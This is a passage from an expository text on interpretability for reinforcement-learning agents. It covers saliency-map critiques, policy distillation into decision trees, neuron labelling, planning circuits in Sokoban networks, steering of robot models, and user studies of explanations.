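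*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims, and one of those experiments only collected more maps. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show such a claim to be false.

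They then tested three such claims. Blurring part of an image produces a picture the game would never show, so the network may respond to it in odd ways. They instead used versions of the games in which an experimenter can move the objects, so that every altered image was still one the game could show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. A trained agent's saliency map is bright at the tunnel, but Atrey and colleagues found that the brightness also depends on where the tunnel is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the map was not mirrored. These results weaken the popular conclusion that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because if it had, the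 bright area should move with the tunnel.

In the map for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its route it was, since the game runs the same way every time. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map had highlighted something that mattered, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

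They also tested the impression that enemies become brighter as they approach. In 1,000 recorded frames, some of the five enemies showed a weak correlation between distance and brightness, as strong as −0.30. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

These experiments are evidence against what people inferred from the maps, but the maps may have been accurate. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right, so the Breakout map may correctly reflect a network with no general idea of a tunnel. The tests covered only one type of agent in two games, too little to estimate how often maps mislead people. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them.

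### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

A network can have a serious fault even when its saliency maps look sensible. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary image-based networks to play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The networks played well, and their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play, although the change should barely affect a player who watches the ball.

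Pong moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 0.996. A network can therefore do well by copying the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Soligo and colleagues found this weakness in their own Pong network after removing most of its connections.

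The map highlighted the opponent's paddle, but it would look the same whether the network used the paddle's position to aim past it, as a good player might, or as a substitute for the ball's position.

The researchers used a different kind of controller, called SCoBots, to find the fault. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a decision tree then replaces the network. In Pong, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This suggested that the controller was relying on the opponent's paddle, and hiding that paddle confirmed it for both SCoBots and the image-based networks.

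They fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new controller could play whether or not the opponent was visible, and its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. Gudimella and colleagues had similarly withheld the second block's position from one of their skills.

### Readable copies of a policy

The decision tree in SCoBots came from VIPER, a distillation method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a network. Saulières lists 34 works that explain a policy through a readable copy, and half of them use decision trees.

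VIPER starts by running the trained network, recording its actions and fitting a decision tree to them. The tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in each state, adds those examples to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree.

Some mistakes cost much more than others, so VIPER gives each state a weight:

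$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after the network takes action $a$ in state $s$. When the ball in Pong is far away, the values of up and down might be 0.50 and 0.49, so the weight is only 0.01. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be 0.9 and −0.5, which gives a weight of 1.4. The weighting therefore directs the tree's limited number of tests to the states where the choice of action most affects the result.

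A copy's score can differ from its fidelity, which is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. A tree could disagree with the network in a fifth of all states and still win every game, if the disagreements occur while the ball is far away. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a copy will match the network over a long series of decisions. If a copy matches the network in 99% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of matching the network through 200 decisions in a row.

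The next table gives average scores (higher is better) for the image-based networks and the SCoBots trees. "With guidance" means people removed inputs they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Image-based network | Tree | Tree with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
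| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Even without guidance, the trees did better than the image-based networks in seven of the nine games. The trees are not copies of those networks, and they received exact object positions from the game's memory, while the networks worked from pictures. The image-based networks also did much better in an older version of some games, scoring 13,297 points in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The table shows that a readable tree can play these games competitively, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost in the copying step.

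The trees also depended on the quantities that people had supplied. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and left only the properties of single objects, the trees got worse in six games, while the neural versions got clearly worse in only one. Each question in such a tree tests only one quantity. If the tree receives the difference in height between the ball and the player's paddle, it can test whether the ball is above the paddle with one question. If it receives only the two heights, it needs many questions to approximate the same comparison, whereas a neural network can compute the difference itself.

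In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) copied the trained network using linear models, which add up weighted inputs instead of checking conditions. They tested the copies in Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman, and report that the copies capture the network's behaviour in critical states and use the same features as the network.

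A copy of a network can choose the same actions while using different features, so both need checking. Suppose a Pong network follows the opponent's paddle, but its copy follows the ball. The paddle and ball are almost always at nearly the same height, so the copy would have excellent fidelity, matching the network at almost every step of a normal game. Anyone who read the copy would wrongly conclude that the network watches the ball.

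An engineer can avoid this problem by discarding the network and using the copy as the controller, so that anyone who inspects the copy is inspecting the controller itself. Wen and colleagues did this with the tree that selects skills for their kitchen robot. The drawbacks are that any performance lost in copying now affects the running system, and that the original network remains unexplained.

### Naming single neurons

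A copy describes a network's behavior from the outside. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out what individual neurons respond to in small networks that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft.

They first wrote down simple conditions, such as "the player's cards total 17" or "the left leg touches the ground". They then recorded 10,000 states and noted when each neuron was active. For each neuron, a program searched for the combination of up to five conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the neuron's activity. The match is

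$$J = \frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the description is true}}{\text{states where either holds}}$$

If a neuron is active in 950 states, its description is true in 970, and both hold in 920, then at least one holds in 1,000 states and the match is 920/1,000, or 0.92.

One blackjack neuron had a match of 0.92 with the description "the player's total is between 17 and 21". Its connections add 0.371 times its activity to the value of sticking and 0.157 times its activity to the value of taking another card. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activity is 2.044, so it raises the value of sticking by about 0.44 more than the value of taking another card. An inspector can therefore see what the neuron detects and how it affects the decision.

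To check the description, Jiang and colleagues changed the player's total from 20 to 14. The neuron became inactive, and the network switched from sticking to taking a card. This result supports the description but does not show that this neuron caused the switch, because the new total also affects every other neuron that depends on the cards. A more direct test would leave the total at 20 and set only this neuron to zero. The network would still stick if it had originally preferred sticking by more than 0.44. The researchers illustrate their check with one changed state for each of three blackjack neurons and one spacecraft neuron, which is a small sample.

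Some descriptions are also hard to use. The description of the tested spacecraft neuron combines five conditions about position, angle and sideways speed, and has no obvious name. Another blackjack neuron has a match of only 0.60, which means the neuron and its description disagree in 40% of the states where the neuron is active or the description is true. The program can only combine conditions that people have written down, so if a neuron responds to something else, the program still returns the nearest description.

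### Reading a plan inside a network

Researchers have gone much further with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate program for planning ahead.

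The network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from those numbers. One probe predicts whether a box will later leave the square and, if so, in which direction. With 32 inputs and five possible answers, it has only 160 weights, too few to do much calculation of its own. Probes that received the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse, so the information about future moves must come largely from the network.

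The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets before the agent has pushed anything. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows became more accurate. In some puzzles, a route first ran into an obstacle, and the network then replaced that route with a longer one.

To find out whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. For each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never", the probe has a list of weights $w_k$. The researchers added this list to the network's numbers $g$ for a square:

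$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built puzzles with a short and a long route. In the agent's last layer, they marked the short route "never" and pointed the first square of the long route in the right direction. The agent then walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random numbers of similar size instead had this effect in only 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts. The results were weaker in the first layer, where the box took the long route in 56.2% of attempts.

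Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network without relying on probes. They went through all 96 of its channels, where a channel is one of the numbers stored for every square, and found 59 that hold parts of the planned routes. Erasing the values these 59 carried over from the previous step reduced the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

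The researchers could then work out how the network plans from the connections between its channels. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This explanation implies that strengthening the connections that extend the routes should help the network plan over longer distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those connections by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 board. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a label that only fits the recorded activity.

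The work also showed that the network's path channels don't represent the length of a route, even though the reward function subtracts 0.1 points for each step. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

When the researchers used a probe to change the agent's own planned movement, the agent changed its action as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when they changed the channels they had identified. The probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. As in Pong, a good prediction did not show which of two related signals the network was using.

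For this network, a log of skills would show an inspector only that "Push Box" is active, while these channels show where the box will go. They also partly explain how the network turns an observation into an action, which dividing a controller into skills does not explain.

But this success depends a lot on the type of network. The network's internal numbers have the same layout as the board, so a researcher can look at a square and see what the network has stored there. The robot arm's skill networks have no such layout. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Even in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied closely, 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

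### Steering a robot model from the inside

Robot models such as π0 are far larger than a Sokoban network. Earlier papers on robot learning sometimes showed which parts of an image models attended to, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that they did not analyse the models' internal representations. Researchers have now begun to analyse these representations with methods developed for language models.

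One method uses a sparse autoencoder. This is an extra network that learns to rebuild the robot model's internal activity $x$ from a small number of fixed patterns:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern, and $f_i$ is its strength at that moment. Most strengths are zero, so an inspector has only a few patterns to consider at a time. She looks at the moments when a pattern is strong and tries to name what they have in common. To test the name, she can add more of the pattern, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, and watch how the robot's movement changes. The same operation changed the planned routes in Sokoban.

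*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes internal directions that correspond to concepts such as how fast and which way a robot moves, and uses them to change the robot's behaviour without retraining. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) continue this work.

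Such tools could help with robots that take commands in words, whose logs record the command but not whether the arm follows it. If an engineer found a pattern of activity for "cup" in the lower model, she could check whether it gets stronger when the command changes from "plate" to "cup" in the same scene. She would still have to watch the arm, since a network can represent a word without acting on it.

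Steering has a similar limit. If adding a large amount of a "fast" pattern makes the arm move faster, the pattern can affect speed. To find out whether the model normally uses the pattern to control speed, an engineer would also have to remove it and see whether the arm loses that control.

### The case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that people should not rely on post-hoc explanations when a mistake could do serious harm. An explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. She also disputes the common belief that a readable model has to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are already meaningful measurements.

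The imaginary Pong copy that follows the ball illustrates her first point, because it would be wrong in just the unusual situation where an inspector needs it. The SCoBots scores partly support her second point, since those trees used meaningful measurements and did well. The evidence from robots is less favourable, as the formulas of Vincze and colleagues sometimes scored far below a large network.

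Her objection is strongest against an explanation meant to cover everything a network does. A narrower claim can be true even though it is incomplete. "This Pong network needs to see the opponent's paddle" describes very little of the network, but an experiment confirmed it, and it was enough to fix a fault. The Sokoban research consists largely of claims like this, each tested separately.

Rudin's argument supports only part of the design that divides a robot arm's controller into Reach, Grasp and Lift. The arm's fixed list of skills is a readable model in her sense, and so are the rules that select skills in NEXUS. But each neural skill is a black box, and its name is an explanation that can be wrong in the way she describes. Even so, a log of active skills, unlike a post-hoc copy, always identifies the network that is in control.

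### Whether explanations help people

The experiments described so far test whether an explanation fits the network. An explanation can fit and still be of no use to the reader, so researchers also need to test whether explanations help people.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people without expert knowledge to work out how an agent played a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars that split the agent's expected reward into its different types, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Only the fourth group understood the agent significantly better than the first.

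NEXUS, a controller made of skills, could easily display such bars because it already estimates future reward separately for each skill. The study suggests that displaying them may not be enough, but with about 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from either kind of explanation alone.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. Some participants received explanations based on a diagram of how actions lead to later results, and they predicted the agent's behaviour better than those who received other explanations or none. People had drawn the diagram's structure by hand, much as designers write a list of subgoals.

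Neither study used a controller with separately trained skills, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a log of skills would help. A fairly simple experiment could test this on the arm of Nouri and colleagues. Every participant would watch videos of failed attempts. Some would also see the log of active skills, while others would see a post-hoc explanation of a flat policy that failed in similar ways. Participants would then suggest what to retrain, and the experimenters could carry out each suggestion and measure whether the arm improved.

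Because such studies are expensive, researchers often measure properties of the explanation instead of testing how well people understand it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning By Distilling Policies Into Programs* uses proxies for simulatability, and the rule counts for NEXUS are proxies too. These measures make it easy to compare many policies, but a policy with few rules can still produce movements that are hard to predict, as with NEXUS.

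### The methods side by side

The first three rows of the table take up the questions an inspector might ask about the arm that had stopped above the cube.

| | Saliency maps | Readable copies | Study of the network's internals | Separately trained skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is it doing this now? | Shows which parts of the image matter | Gives the copy's conditions for the action | Sometimes, as with the plans in Sokoban | Yes, if people can read the selector |
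| What did the designers train it to achieve? | No | No | No, though it may show what the network learned instead | Yes, through each skill's reward and exit set |
| How does the network produce the movement? | No | No, the copy uses a simpler calculation | Partly | No |
| Does it work on an existing network? | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with a lot of work | No |
| Effect on performance | None | None, unless the copy takes control | None, unless someone changes the network | Can go either way; the arm's chain did worse than its flat policy |
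| How to check faithfulness | Move or hide objects | Compare actions and features, including in unusual states | Remove or change the activity and watch the behaviour | The log of active skills is exact; test whether each skill does what its name suggests |
| Typical failure | People read too much into a bright area | The copy takes the right action for the wrong reason | A label fits only because two things occur together | The name describes the intention and not the behaviour |

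The choice often depends on whether a trained network already exists. A company that runs a flat policy can make a saliency map of it the same day, whereas dividing the controller into skills means designing rewards and training again. Designers of a new controller can decide before they start how much they want to know about its structure.

Post-hoc methods are least suited to answering the question about the designers' aims. A flat policy also has a reward function that an inspector can read, but it covers the whole task and doesn't show what the designers wanted from one part of it, such as the half-second in which the wrist turns.

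### Explaining a single skill

An engineer could use the two approaches together to answer different questions, first dividing the controller and then applying post-hoc methods to each skill. The division should make those methods easier to apply, because each skill has one narrow job and sometimes fewer inputs, and the stored starting states are a suitable set of situations to study. A decision tree that copies only Grasp could probably be smaller than one that copies the whole task, although a robot arm would need a tree that outputs seven numbers instead of choosing a joystick direction.

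Post-hoc methods would face the same difficulty inside a skill as in Pong. The cube and the gripper normally rise together, so standalone tests can't show which of them Lift has learned to raise, and post-hoc methods might not either. A saliency measurement might give weight to both heights. A copy could match the network's actions using either height, and a probe could probably read both from the network's internal activity.

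An engineer would still need the test with a slipping cube. Feeding the network a false height for the cube instead might produce strange behavior, because its training included no such mismatch. If Lift continues exactly as before when the cube slips, it does not depend on the cube's height. If its movements change, they depend on the cube, but she would need to vary the slip in several ways to learn what goal the network has learned for the cube.

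Once a skill is frozen, an analysis of its neurons stays valid, as do its test results. With a flat policy, an engineer might have to repeat the analysis after every update, because retraining can change what each neuron does.
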